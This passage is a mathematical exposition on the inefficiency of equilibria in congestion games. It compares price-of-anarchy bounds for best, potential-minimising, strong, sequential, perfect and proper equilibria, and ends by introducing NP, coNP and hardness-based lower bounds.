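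## Counting only the best, coalition-proof or sequential outcomes

The price of anarchy counts every Nash equilibrium, including those that all players would prefer to leave together. The ratio for the same class of games is different if one counts only the best equilibrium, the equilibria that minimise Rosenthal's potential, the equilibria that no group of players wants to leave, or the outcomes that arise when players move in turn. Perfect and proper equilibria are another selection, based on small mistakes by players. For players of equal size, the worst cases compare as follows.

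| Outcomes counted | Affine costs | Costs of degree d |
|---|---|---|
| All Nash equilibria | 5/2 | (d/ln d)^(d+1) |
| Best Nash equilibrium | 1.577 | proportional to d |
| Minimisers of the potential | 1.577 | proportional to d |
| Strong equilibria | 5/2 | (d/ln d)^(d+1) |
| Strong equilibria, all players have the same actions | below 5/2 | at most 2^d · (2^(d+1) − 1) |
| Sequential play, two players | 3/2 | – |
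| Sequential play, three players | 2.13 | – |
| Sequential play, any number of players | unbounded | unbounded |

### An upper bound from the potential

The price of stability is the ratio for the best equilibrium. It is hard to bound directly, because nothing identifies the best equilibrium in an arbitrary game. The usual method bounds a particular equilibrium instead, an outcome s that minimises the potential Φ. If s* is an optimal outcome, then Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*). For polynomial costs of degree d, the social cost lies between Φ and (d + 1)Φ, so

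C(s) ≤ (d + 1) · Φ(s) ≤ (d + 1) · Φ(s*) ≤ (d + 1) · C(s*).

The price of stability is therefore at most 2 for affine costs and at most 5 for degree 4, where the price of anarchy is 267.6.

This argument never uses the fact that s is an equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias added that fact and lowered the affine bound from 2 to 1.6. For costs c(x) = x, with loads x in s and y in s*, the two available inequalities are

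Σ x² ≤ Σ (xy + y), because no player gains by switching alone, and

Σ (x² + x) ≤ Σ (y² + y), because Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*).

Adding the inequalities gives, for each resource, 2x² on the left and xy + y² + 2y − x on the right. For nonnegative integers x and y, the right side is at most x²/8 + 3y². Summing over resources gives 2C(s) ≤ C(s)/8 + 3C(s*), so the ratio C(s)/C(s*) is at most 8/5.

Equal weights are not the best choice. Multiply the first inequality by 4 − 2√3 (about 0.536) and the second by 2√3 − 3 (about 0.464) before adding. The right side minus the unwanted terms is then at most λy² + μx² for each resource, with λ = 2√3 − 2 and μ = 7 − 4√3, and

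λ/(1 − μ) = 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577.

To check the integer inequality, let u = y − (2 − √3)x. Its two sides then differ by u² − u + (3√3 − 5)x. Since u² − u is at least −1/4, this difference is positive for x ≥ 2, and the cases x = 0 and x = 1 are easy to check by hand. The same constants work for costs ax + b with nonnegative a and b.

### Making every equilibrium bad

A lower bound on the price of stability requires a game with no good equilibrium, so the proof must show that no low-cost outcome is an equilibrium. The three-player game with ratio 5/2 does not qualify, because its optimum is also an equilibrium. A player who leaves the short action at the optimum would raise their cost from 2 to 6.

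Christodoulou and Koutsoupias do this by making the bad action dominant, meaning it is best for a player whatever the others do. The smallest useful game in their family has four players and four shared resources, r_1 to r_4, each with a cost equal to its load. Player i can take either the three shared resources numbered for the other players, or r_i and a private resource that costs slightly more than 5.

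If k of the other three players take three shared resources, player i's cost is 6 + k for doing the same and slightly more than 6 + k for the alternative. Everyone therefore takes three shared resources and has a cost of 9, although each player's cost would be only a little over 6 if all chose the alternative. The ratio can be made as close to 3/2 as one likes, and the game has no other Nash or correlated equilibrium.

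The full construction has N players, one shared resource for every group of m players, and further resources that each belong to one player or a pair. As N grows with m at about 21 per cent of N, the ratio approaches 1 + 1/√3. The ratio converges quickly as players are added, but the game becomes very large. With 100 players and m = 21, the ratio is 1.574 and the game has about 2 × 10^21 resources.

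Christodoulou and Koutsoupias published this game in 2005 with bounds of 1.577 and 1.6. Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors later closed the gap, and Christodoulou and colleagues list 1.577 as the exact value for affine costs in their 2026 paper on coordination mechanisms.

Pigou's two roads show that the price of stability grows with the degree d, because with many drivers even the best equilibrium's cost ratio approaches the nonatomic ratio, which is of order d/ln d. Christodoulou and Gairing proved that the price of stability grows in proportion to d, so the bound of d + 1 is tight up to a constant factor.

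The price of stability falls further if players move only when doing so cuts their cost by more than a factor of α. Christodoulou and colleagues show that it is then at most (d + 1)/α, for α between 1 and d + 1. At α = d + 1 the optimum is stable. When a player switches away from their strategy in the optimum, leaving it lowers the total cost by at least their old cost, and joining the new one raises the total by at most d + 1 times their new cost. The total cannot fall below the optimum, so no player can cut their own cost by more than a factor of d + 1.

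### Players of different sizes

The potential method fails for weighted players because their games need not have a potential. Affine costs are an exception, with a bound of 2. For higher degrees d, the best known lower bound was for a long time of order d, and the best known upper bound was Φ_d^(d+1) (here Φ_d is the root of (x + 1)^d = x^(d+1), not the potential). The lower bound came from games with players of equal weight, and the upper bound came from the price of anarchy.

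Christodoulou and colleagues showed that the true value is close to the upper end by constructing games whose only equilibrium costs roughly (Φ_d/2)^(d+1) times the optimum. At degree 10 that expression is about 59,000, whereas the best equilibrium costs at most 11 times the optimum when players have equal weights. In these constructed games, the players' weights form a geometric sequence, and each player interacts with a limited number of neighbours in the sequence. One player has an action that is worse than another of their actions, whatever the other players do. Once that action is eliminated, a second player also has an action that can be eliminated, and so on until a single outcome remains. This elimination also rules out other mixed and correlated equilibria.

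Even if each player uses only one resource, the price of stability grows at least like 2^d/d. In general games, unequal weights matter far more for the price of stability than for the price of anarchy. A designer who can recommend an equilibrium therefore gains a great deal when players have equal weights, but has no comparable guarantee when the weights vary widely. A weaker guarantee holds for approximate equilibria. Some approximate equilibrium costs at most (d + 3)/2 times the optimum, and the tolerance it requires rises from a constant to d + 1 as the weights become more unequal.

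### Equilibria that minimise the potential

The price of stability assumes that somebody steers players to the best equilibrium. Minimisers of the potential are a less arbitrary choice, since players might reach them without help. Asadpour and Saberi (2009), in *On the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria in Congestion Games*, proposed a ratio that counts only these outcomes. Kawase and Makino call it the potential-optimal price of anarchy, as *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (2012) explains, and also define a version for the best minimiser.

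In a single game, the worst potential minimiser can be worse than the best equilibrium. This happens in the example with four drivers and two roads, where every equilibrium minimises the potential. But over all affine games, the worst-minimiser ratio has the same supremum as the best-equilibrium ratio. The proof of the upper bound of 1.577 applies to every minimiser, and the lower bound comes from games with only one equilibrium, which must then be the minimiser. For degree d, the same reasoning shows that the worst-minimiser ratio is at least the price of stability and at most d + 1.

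The case for minimisers comes from a model of noisy choice called logit response. From time to time one randomly chosen player reconsiders, and picks each action with probability proportional to e^(−β · cost), given what the others are doing. A large β means little noise. Take two outcomes s and t that differ only in player i's action. A move from s to t is more likely than the reverse by the factor

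e^(−β · (C_i(t) − C_i(s))) = e^(−β · (Φ(t) − Φ(s))).

The two sides are equal by the definition of a potential, so in the long run each outcome s occurs with probability proportional to e^(−β · Φ(s)). As the noise vanishes, all the probability moves to the outcomes that minimise Φ.

In the road example, five outcomes minimise the potential. In four of them one driver takes the wide road, and in the fifth nobody does. Each has probability 1/5 in the limit, so the expected social cost is 13.6, between the best equilibrium's 13 and the worst one's 16. This result depends on players reconsidering one at a time. If several may switch at once, the formula no longer holds and other outcomes can keep positive probability in the limit.

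Outside congestion games with rising costs, the values are known less precisely. Kawase and Makino studied networks whose users split the cost of each link, with at least one user at every node and a common destination. They proved that with k users, potential minimisers cost at most of order √(log k) times the optimum, and gave an example where the ratio grows like √(log log k). For load balancing, where jobs choose machines, *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria* (2015) improves the upper and lower bounds but leaves a gap between them. Its proof uses only local properties of the minimisers, and the paper suggests that closing the gap requires global properties.

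### Equilibria that no coalition wants to leave

In the three-player game with ratio 5/2, players 1 and 2 can break the bad equilibrium by switching together, which lowers their costs from 5 each to 4 and 3. This example leaves open whether allowing such agreements eliminates the worst equilibria in general.

Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium is an outcome in which no group of players can jointly change their actions so that every member gains. The strong price of anarchy is the ratio for the worst strong equilibrium. A weaker requirement is that the equilibrium be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. In *Strong and Pareto Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (2009), Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair found that for affine costs the worst-case ratio is still 5/2 in general for both kinds of equilibrium, but lower when all players have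 the same actions available.

Proofs of upper bounds for strong equilibria consider a sequence of shrinking coalitions. If all players moved together from the equilibrium s to the optimum s*, at least one of them, labelled player 1, would not gain. If everyone except player 1 moved, at least one of those moving, labelled player 2, would not gain. Continuing in this way shows that, for each i, C_i(s) is at most player i's cost if players 1 to i − 1 stayed put and all the others, including i, moved. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) develops a general condition, coalitional smoothness, that bounds the strong price of anarchy.

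These inequalities help only if later players' moves reduce congestion for earlier players. A variant of the three-player game shows how this can fail. It has n players in a line instead of a circle, and each resource's cost again equals its load. Player i's short action is {h_i, g_i} and the long action is {h_(i+1), h_(i+2), g_(i+1)}. Players 1 and 2 incur extra costs of 2 and 1, respectively, for their short actions, because they have fewer predecessors to add load to their resources.

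If everyone takes the long action, the first and last players pay 4 and all others pay 5. Now let any group switch to their short actions, and look at the member with the lowest number. The players just before this one have not moved. From the third player onwards, the switch therefore costs 3 + 2 = 5, as in the original game, and the extra charges bring the cost to 4 for player 1 and 5 for player 2. This member never gains, whatever the rest of the group does, so the outcome is a strong equilibrium. The ratio is at least

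(5n − 2)/(2n + 3),

which is 2.45 for a hundred players and tends to 5/2. A tiny extra charge on every short action makes the lowest-numbered member strictly worse off, so the outcome is also Pareto-optimal. Cutting open the circular games for higher degrees works in the same way, so coalitions do not lower the worst-case ratio at any degree.

With identical action sets, players can also exchange roles, which gives coalitions more ways to deviate. Let e_k and o_k be the k-th costs in sorted order at a strong equilibrium and at the optimum. If o_k were below e_k for every k, all players could gain by moving together to the optimum, with the player ranked k at the equilibrium taking the role ranked k at the optimum. A strong equilibrium rules this out, so o_k is at least e_k for some k. Two further facts extend this comparison to all players.

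- At equilibrium, a player who copies another's action pays at most 2^d times what the other pays now. No equilibrium cost therefore exceeds 2^d · e_k.
- At the optimum, moving one player onto another's action cannot lower the social cost. No player's cost there therefore exceeds 2^(d+1) − 1 times any other player's.

The ratio is thus at most 2^d · (2^(d+1) − 1). This bound is useless for low degrees. At degree 4 it is 496, which is more than the bound for all equilibria. At degree 10, however, it is about 2.1 million, compared with 89 million for all equilibria. The same argument applies to Pareto-optimal equilibria.

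The main weakness of strong equilibria is that they may not exist. The four-player game that gave a price of stability near 3/2 has none, since its only Nash equilibrium costs each player 9 and all four could agree to switch to outcomes costing each about 6. The strong price of anarchy doesn't cover such games. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria*, report that it is computationally hard to decide whether strong or Pareto-optimal equilibria exist, to recognise them and to find them, even in seemingly special classes of games.

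### Players who move in turn

Some bad equilibria depend on everyone choosing at the same time. Suppose n users each pick one of two machines, with fixed costs of n and slightly more than 1, and the users of a machine split its cost equally. If all pick the expensive machine, each pays 1, and a user who switched alone would pay slightly more. If they choose one after another, early users can pick the cheap machine and rely on later ones to follow. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos proposed the sequential price of anarchy with this example in mind in *The Curse of Simultaneity* (2012).

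In a sequential game, the players move in a fixed order, and each sees all earlier choices. A strategy specifies an action for every possible history. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies are optimal after every history, even those that never occur. One can find such an equilibrium by backward induction, starting with the last player's best reply to each history. The sequential price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst resulting outcome, over all orders of play, divided by the optimum. Paes Leme and colleagues showed that it is at most of order log n for games in which users share the costs of machines, while the ordinary price of anarchy for these games is n.

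In affine congestion games, moving in turn also helps if there are very few players. *The Sequential Price of Anarchy for Affine Congestion Games with Few Players* (de Jong and Uetz, 2019) proves that the exact value for two players is 3/2, compared with 2 for simultaneous play. A game with three resources, with costs x, x and 2x, attains 3/2. Player 1 chooses between the first two resources and player 2 between the last two. At the optimum, player 1 takes the first and player 2 the second, for a total cost of 2. But player 1 is indifferent and may take the second. Player 2 is then indifferent too and may take the third, which raises the total to 3.

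Besides the actions in the two outcomes, the upper bound needs only player 2's best reply B to player 1's optimal action. When nobody else is present, let player 1's optimal action cost v_1 and B cost v_B. Let o be the extra cost that each player causes the other if these two actions overlap, and let O_1 and O_2 be the players' costs at the optimum. Because B is a best reply, v_B + o ≤ O_2. The players' costs C_1 and C_2 in the sequential outcome then satisfy three inequalities.

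- C_1 ≤ v_1 + o, since player 1 could have taken the optimal action and faced B.
- C_2 ≤ 2v_B ≤ 2O_2 − 2o, since player 2 could have played B, and sharing at most doubles an affine cost.
- C_2 ≤ v_B + C_1 ≤ O_2 + v_1, since player 1's resources add at most C_1 to the cost of B.

Twice the first plus the other two gives 2(C_1 + C_2) ≤ 3v_1 + 3O_2 ≤ 3(O_1 + O_2), as required.

For three players, de Jong and Uetz reduced the problem to a linear program. Only two actions of the first player, three of the second and seven of the third matter, and a resource is defined by which of these twelve actions contain it, so there are at most 2^12 − 1 = 4,095 resources. The sequential price of anarchy is 1039/488, or about 2.13, compared with 5/2 for simultaneous play. With four players, the fourth would need 43 actions, and the program would need 2^55 − 1 resources. A smaller search found a four-player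 game with a ratio above 2.55, which exceeds the 5/2 for simultaneous play. *Computing the Sequential Price of Anarchy of Affine Congestion Games* (van den Bosse, 2021) uses column generation, which adds variables to a linear program only as they are needed, to compute the four-player value.

According to *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players*, sequential play lowers the price of anarchy in two-player games with affine costs for every pair of weights, but the improvement vanishes as the difference between the weights grows.

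### Why moving in turn can make things worse

A refinement of Nash equilibrium cannot have a higher price of anarchy than Nash equilibrium itself, but the outcome of sequential play need not be a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Correa and colleagues show how this happens in a small network where two drivers travel from S to T and each road's cost is a multiple of its load.

| Road | Cost with x drivers |
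|---|---|
| S to A, main road | x |
| S to A, side road | 2x |
| A to B | x |
| B to C | 0 |
| C to T | x |
| A to C | 0 |
| B to T | 0 |
| S to T, direct | 4x |

At the optimum, one driver takes S–A–B–T and the other takes S–A–C–T. They use different roads to A, and the total cost is 5. In one sequential equilibrium, driver 1 takes S–A–B–C–T, at a cost of 3. Every route then has a cost of at least 4 for driver 2, who takes the direct road, and the total cost is 7.

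S–A–B–T would cost driver 1 only 2 if driver 2 stayed on the direct road. In a simultaneous game driver 1 would switch to it, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. But here driver 2 moves later and would respond to the switch by taking S–A–C–T and sharing the main road to A, which brings driver 1's cost back to 3. Driver 1's longer route occupies both roads that driver 2 might want. Small changes to the costs make this equilibrium unique while keeping the ratio near 7/5. For two players with the same origin and destination, the sequential price of anarchy is exactly 7/5, compared with 8/5 in the simultaneous game.

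This also shows why the standard upper-bound proof fails. It begins with C_i(s) ≤ C_i(s*_i, s_−i), where all other players keep their actions. When players move in turn, a player who deviates can assume only that earlier players' actions stay fixed, and must compare the present outcome with one in which every later player may have responded.

With many players, those responses can serve as punishment. Correa and colleagues build a network with one origin, one destination and x consecutive stages, where x is a square number. Each stage has many parallel roads, and the cost of each road is 1/x times its load. A driver needs only one road per stage, and in the optimum nearly all drivers share no roads and have a total cost of 1. But zero-cost links allow a driver to use several roads in the same stage.

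In the bad equilibrium, almost every driver uses √x roads per stage, and each of those roads has √x users, so the driver's cost is √x · √x · (1/x) · x = x. If a driver takes fewer roads, later drivers crowd onto them until at least one of the driver's roads in every stage has x users, so the driver's cost is still at least x. This punishment is credible because a later driver who carries it out has a cost just under 2, while one who refuses would have a cost of at least 2 once the remaining drivers have moved.

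The ratio therefore has no constant bound, even when costs are affine and all players share an origin and destination. With n players, the ratio is at most n, and the construction gives at least √n/(8√6), which exceeds 5/2 only when n is above about 2,400.

Correa and colleagues concede that the construction may seem unrealistic. Drivers must follow a detailed plan of punishments, although finding the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium is NP-hard even for two drivers. The construction also relies on ties, and the same network has another subgame perfect equilibrium with an optimal outcome. On extension-parallel networks, the ratio is bounded if no player ever faces a tie. It is not known whether the same is true of all symmetric congestion games without ties.

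## Testing whether perfect and proper equilibria do better

The equilibrium with ratio 5/2 in the three-player game depends on a tie, because each player's long action costs 5 and the short one would also cost 5. If the other players occasionally choose the wrong action, the tie may break and the bad equilibrium may disappear. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium and Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium make this idea precise. Both rule out the bad equilibrium in the three-player game, which lowers the ratio from 5/2 to 1. Across all affine games the ratio remains 5/2, because a small change to the game lets the bad equilibrium survive such mistakes.

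### Perfect equilibrium

Let x_i(a) be the probability that player i chooses action a. A profile x is fully mixed if all these probabilities are positive. For a number ε > 0, a fully mixed profile is ε-perfect if, for every player i and all actions a and b,

a has a higher expected cost than b against the others' play ⇒ x_i(a) ≤ ε.

A perfect equilibrium is a limit of ε-perfect profiles as ε tends to zero. Selten's original 1975 definition instead sets a small minimum probability for every action, and Weibull (2015, *Lecture 4*) notes that the two definitions are equivalent. To be perfect, an equilibrium only has to be robust to one sequence of vanishing mistakes, however implausible.

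The simplest test is the common-payoff game from Anagnostides and colleagues, which has an infinite ratio. Its two players both receive 1 if each chooses their first action, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is a Nash equilibrium. But if the opponent chooses the first action with probability t > 0, a player's first action yields t and the second yields 0. An ε-perfect profile therefore gives the second action a probability of at most ε. Only the equilibrium where both players choose their first action is perfect, so the ratio falls from infinity to 1.

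The second action in this game is weakly dominated because it is never better than the first and sometimes worse. Such an action does strictly worse against any fully mixed profile, so no perfect equilibrium uses it. Weibull reports that, with two players, every Nash equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is perfect. With more players, such an equilibrium may not be perfect.

### Proper equilibrium

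Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, added a condition on which mistakes are likely. A fully mixed profile is ε-proper if

a has a higher expected cost than b against the others' play ⇒ x_i(a) ≤ ε · x_i(b).

A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles. Since x_i(b) is at most 1, every ε-proper profile is ε-perfect, so every proper equilibrium is perfect. Every perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

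Myerson's example extends the two-by-two game with a third action for each player. In *Computational Game Theory*, Dán (2025) lists the payoffs, which are the same for both players.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| M | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| B | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The pure Nash equilibria are (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). (B, R) is not perfect, because M weakly dominates B. Adding B and R makes (M, C) perfect, which it was not before. Suppose the column player intends to play C but plays L and R by mistake with probability ε each. The row player's expected payoff is then −8ε from T, −7ε from M and about −7 from B, so M is best. By the same reasoning, C is best for the column player.

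This requires the row player to choose B by mistake as often as T, although B costs about 7 more. In an ε-proper profile, the row player chooses B at most ε times as often as T. For the column player, the advantage of L over C when the row player chooses T then outweighs its disadvantage when the row player chooses B, so L is better than C. The only proper equilibrium is (T, L).

Even a strictly dominated action, one that is always worse than some other action, can have this effect. In Weibull's example, a monopolist threatens to fight a firm that might enter the market, and the firm stays out. This equilibrium is not perfect, because the monopolist would do better to yield if the firm entered by mistake. The threat becomes part of a perfect equilibrium if the firm has a third action that is always bad for the firm but makes fighting worthwhile for the monopolist, because fighting is the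 better choice when the firm makes this new mistake three times as often as it enters. The equilibrium is still not proper, because the new mistake is worse for the firm than entering.

Perfect and proper equilibria coincide when every player has at most two actions. In an ε-perfect profile, a player's costlier action has probability at most ε, so the other has probability at least 1 − ε, and the profile is also ε/(1 − ε)-proper.

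### Pure equilibria of both kinds in potential games

In many games all perfect equilibria are mixed, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that potential games always have pure perfect and pure proper equilibria. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean had already proved this for perfect equilibria in 2014.

For perfect equilibria, let each player choose an intended action and play every other action by mistake with probability ε. The expected value of the potential Φ is a potential for this game of intentions, so when a combination of intended actions minimises it, no player can gain by intending something else. The resulting profile is therefore ε-perfect. Since there are finitely many combinations, one of them minimises the expected potential for a sequence of ε's that tends to zero, and that combination is a pure perfect equilibrium. For proper equilibria, players instead choose a ranking of their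 actions and play the first, second and third with probabilities proportional to 1, ε and ε².

The combination found in this way also minimises Φ in the original game. In an affine game, every minimiser of Φ has cost at most 1.577 times the optimum, so the best perfect or proper equilibrium does too. The worst-case price of stability is therefore the same as for Nash equilibria.

In a single game, however, perfection can remove the best equilibrium, because it rules out choices that are fragile for the individual player, whether or not they are good for the group. In the first example, with four drivers, the wide road always takes 4 minutes and the narrow road takes at most 4, so choosing the wide road is weakly dominated. The equilibrium with one driver on the wide road, which has a total time of 13 minutes, is therefore not perfect. The only perfect equilibrium has all four drivers on the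 narrow road, for a total of 16 minutes. The price of anarchy is still 4/3, but the price of stability rises from 13/12 to 4/3.

### The three-player game under small mistakes

In the three-player affine game, the refinement removes the worst equilibrium instead. The table gives player 1's costs for every combination of the other players' actions.

| Player 2 | Player 3 | Cost of player 1's long action | Cost of player 1's short action |
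|---|---|---|---|
| long | long | 5 | 5 |
| short | long | 6 | 4 |
| long | short | 5 | 3 |
| short | short | 6 | 2 |

Player 1's long action ties with the short one if both other players choose their long actions, and otherwise costs more. It is therefore weakly dominated, and by symmetry so are the long actions of players 2 and 3. Piliouras and colleagues call the long actions "almost everywhere strictly dominated" because the profiles where the two actions tie have zero volume among all mixed profiles.

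If players 2 and 3 choose their short actions with probabilities p and q, player 1's expected cost is 2(p + q) higher for the long action than for the short one. In an ε-perfect profile, every player therefore chooses the long action with probability at most ε. In the only perfect equilibrium, everyone chooses the short action, which is the optimum.

The four-player quadratic game behaves the same way. The long and short actions both cost 115 if all the other players choose long, and the long action costs at least 26 more than the short one in every other case.

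The road network with four drivers and three junctions, which also has a ratio of 5/2, is less simple, because its bad actions are not dominated. Suppose all drivers take their detours except driver 3. Driver 1's detour then costs 2 and the direct road 3. Mistakes by driver 3 thus make driver 1's detour more attractive, while mistakes by drivers 2 and 4 make it less so. If driver j takes the direct road with probability t_j, the detour costs

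- 2t_2 + 2t_4 − t_3 more than the direct road for driver 1, and
- 2t_1 + 2t_3 − t_4 more than the direct road for driver 2.

Both drivers keep to their detours only if neither expression is positive. That requires t_3 to be at least twice t_4 and t_4 to be at least twice t_3, which is impossible when t_3 and t_4 are positive. The bad equilibrium is therefore not perfect, although none of its actions is weakly dominated. With more than two players, checking for dominated actions can only show that an equilibrium is not perfect.

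### Making the bad equilibrium strict

These results cover only particular games. To test whether the supremum over the whole class falls, we can take the three-player game and add to each player's short action a resource that only that player can use, with constant cost δ > 0. The new game is still affine with nonnegative coefficients.

If everyone chooses the long action, each player still has a cost of 5, and switching alone would cost 5 + δ. The equilibrium is now strict, meaning that each player's action is their only best reply. Strict equilibria are always pure, as van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, points out, and a game need not have one. If everyone chooses the short action, each player has a cost of 2 + δ. The ratio is

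5/(2 + δ),

which is 2.38 for δ = 0.1 and 2.49 for δ = 0.01.

Weibull states that every strict equilibrium is both perfect and proper. We can check this directly for two actions. Let each player choose the short action with probability η = ε/(1 + ε) and the long action otherwise, so that the short action is exactly ε times as likely as the long one. The long action's expected cost exceeds the short action's by 4η − δ. If ε is less than δ/4, this difference is negative, so the short action costs more and its probability is small enough for the profile to be ε-proper. The profile tends to the bad equilibrium as ε tends to zero.

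A small δ gives little protection against mistakes. For δ = 0.01, the long action is better only if the players make mistakes less than once in 400 choices. This is enough under the definitions, because the probability of mistakes tends to zero while the costs stay fixed.

Strictness is convenient for lower-bound proofs because checking it takes only one comparison per alternative action. Checking perfection directly can be much harder. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that verifying whether a pure outcome is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard, even with three players whose payoffs are always equal.

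### The same supremum for every degree

Piliouras and colleagues remark that the bad equilibria of worst-case games can be made strict by perturbing the games slightly. Anagnostides and colleagues give a conditional lower bound for perfect and proper equilibria that is below the Nash value, and they left an explicit construction to future research. The private resource provides such a construction for every degree. The general argument that follows is derived here and is not a published theorem.

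Take any polynomial congestion game of degree d with a pure Nash equilibrium s and an optimal outcome s*.

1. **Delete all other actions.** Keep only s_i and s*_i for each player i. As in the construction of worst-case games, s is still an equilibrium and the costs of s and s* do not change.
2. **Charge for the optimal action.** For every player with s_i ≠ s*_i, add a private resource of constant cost δ to s*_i. Constants are polynomials of degree 0, so the game stays in the class.
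3. **Check strictness.** Before the change, switching to s*_i could not lower player i's cost. Now it raises that cost by at least δ.
4. **Check properness.** Let each player with two actions choose s*_i with probability ε/(1 + ε) and s_i otherwise. As ε tends to zero, the expected costs tend to those at s, where s*_i is strictly costlier. For small ε the profile is therefore ε-proper.
5. **Compare the costs.** The cost of s has not changed, and the cost of s* has risen by at most nδ, where n is the number of players. The ratio is at least C(s)/(C(s*) + nδ), which tends to C(s)/C(s*) as δ tends to zero.

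Strict equilibria can therefore reach or approach every ratio that a pure Nash equilibrium can reach. The upper bounds for Nash equilibria also apply to perfect and proper equilibria, so all these concepts have the same price of anarchy: 5/2 for affine costs, 115/12 for quadratic costs, and the formula of Aland and co-authors for every degree. In the quadratic game, for example, the ratio is 115/(12 + δ), or 9.50 for δ = 0.1.

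The proof uses the cost functions only in the second step, so it works for any set of cost functions that contains the positive constants, provided that players may have arbitrary action sets. Requiring equilibria to be perfect can therefore lower the worst-case ratio only in classes of games that restrict the players' action sets or exclude small constant costs.

### Values attained and values approached

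Hill and colleagues proved that players are indifferent in every game that attains the bound, so a strict equilibrium can approach the bound but never attain it. Perfect and proper equilibria allow ties, so this result does not settle whether they do better. That depends on the degree of the polynomials.

| Pure equilibria counted | Affine costs, 5/2 | Quadratic costs, 115/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | attained | attained |
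| Perfect | approached only | attained |
| Proper | approached only | attained |
| Strict | approached only | approached only |

For affine costs, suppose that a pure equilibrium s costs exactly 5/2 times the optimum s*. Then every inequality in the upper-bound proof holds with equality. Every resource that contributes to either cost must therefore have a cost function of the form a·x, exactly one user in s*, and one or two users in s, all different from its user in s*.

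Now let the players mix their actions in any way. For each player, we subtract the expected cost of the optimal action from that of the equilibrium action, then add up these differences resource by resource. For each resource, let t be the probability that the player who uses it in s* chooses an action containing it.

- A resource with two users in s contributes at least a(1 + 2t).
- A resource with one user in s contributes at least a(t − 1).

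If everyone plays s, then t is zero for all these resources, and the contributions are a and −a. They add up to zero because all players are indifferent. In a fully mixed profile every t is positive, so the total is positive. At least one player's equilibrium action then has a higher expected cost than their optimal action, so an ε-perfect profile gives that equilibrium action a probability of at most ε. Such profiles cannot converge to s, so s is not perfect, however many actions the players have.

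This proof relies on expected costs being linear in the probabilities. With quadratic costs, a third action can keep the bad equilibrium from being ruled out, much as in Myerson's example. In the four-player game, let player i's third action be the long action with h_(i+1) replaced by a private resource of constant cost 9. If everyone else chooses the long action, each of a player's three actions costs 115.

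Suppose each player chooses the third action by mistake with a small probability p and the short action with a much smaller probability q.

- When another player chooses the third action, one h loses a user. For two of the three other players, this lowers the cost of the long action by 5. For the remaining one, it lowers the cost of the short action by 7. On balance the long action becomes cheaper than the short one by about 3p.
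- The long and third actions differ only in h_(i+1) and its replacement. One other player's short action would raise the cost of h_(i+1) by 7, and those of the other two would each lower it by 5. The long action is therefore cheaper than the third by about 3q.

The long action has the lowest cost and the short action the highest. With p = ε² and q = ε³, the profile is ε-proper for all small ε, so the bad equilibrium is proper. The third action never costs less than 33, so the optimum still costs 12 per player and the ratio is exactly 115/12.

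### Symmetric games and fixed networks

The general argument does not work as it stands for symmetric games. Deleting different actions for different players, or giving them private resources, destroys the symmetry. A modified construction avoids both steps. Let s and s* be an equilibrium and an optimal outcome of a symmetric game with n players, and give every player the same 2n actions:

- A_k, for k from 1 to n, consists of s_k and a new resource t_k with cost δ·x;
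- B_k, for k from 1 to n, consists of s*_k and a new resource u with constant cost 2δ.

If each player i chooses A_i, the new resources add δ to their cost. Switching to another A_k would add 2δ, because player k is already using t_k, and so would switching to any B_k. Neither switch could lower a player's cost in the original game, so both are now strictly worse. The optimal outcome costs at most 2nδ more than before. In symmetric affine games with n players, the ratio of a strict equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost can therefore approach (5n − 2)/(2n + 1) as δ shrinks, which is the price of anarchy for all Nash equilibria.

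Road networks are more restrictive, because a driver may use any route between the origin and the destination. If new roads are allowed, the network with three junctions can be made strict. We split junction A into two points, one at the start of each road out of A. We then give every driver a separate starting point, with a link of cost δ towards the direct road and a free link towards the detour. The four detours cost 10 in total and the direct roads cost 4 + 4δ, so the ratio again tends to 5/2 as δ tends to 0.

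On the original network, no affine costs with nonnegative coefficients make the four detours a strict equilibrium. Let T be the sum of the slopes of the two roads out of A, and K the total cost of the roads B–C and C–B with one driver on each. Adding the conditions for drivers 1 and 2 gives K < T. The conditions for drivers 3 and 4 imply that 2T is less than the total cost of B–C and C–B with two drivers on each. That cost is at most 2K, so T < K, which contradicts K < T.

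To find out whether perfection helps on a given network, one therefore has to examine that network's equilibria. Perfection lowers the ratio from 5/2 to 1 for pure equilibria on the network with three junctions, where each road's cost equals its load or is zero, but leaves it at 4/3 on the two roads with four drivers. The argument also leaves open whether perfection lowers the worst-case ratio over all networks where drivers share an origin and destination, because every driver can use any road added to such a network.

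## Deriving lower bounds from computational hardness

The lower bounds so far come from particular games. One can also prove a lower bound without constructing a game, by showing that if all equilibria were good, they would help to solve an optimisation problem that is hard even to approximate. Anagnostides and colleagues used this method to obtain their conditional bound of 2 for perfect and proper equilibria with affine costs. Unlike a bound from a particular game, this bound still holds when tolls change the players' costs.

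### NP, coNP and PLS

A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the input length in steps. One such problem is whether a congestion game has an outcome with social cost at most 100, because the outcome itself is the certificate. A problem belongs to coNP if every "no" has a certificate of this kind. Certifying a "no" in the example apparently requires ruling out every outcome, and a game with thirty players and two actions each has about a billion outcomes.

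A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they differ, no NP-complete problem has certificates for all its "no" answers. The assumption that NP ≠ coNP implies the better-known P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

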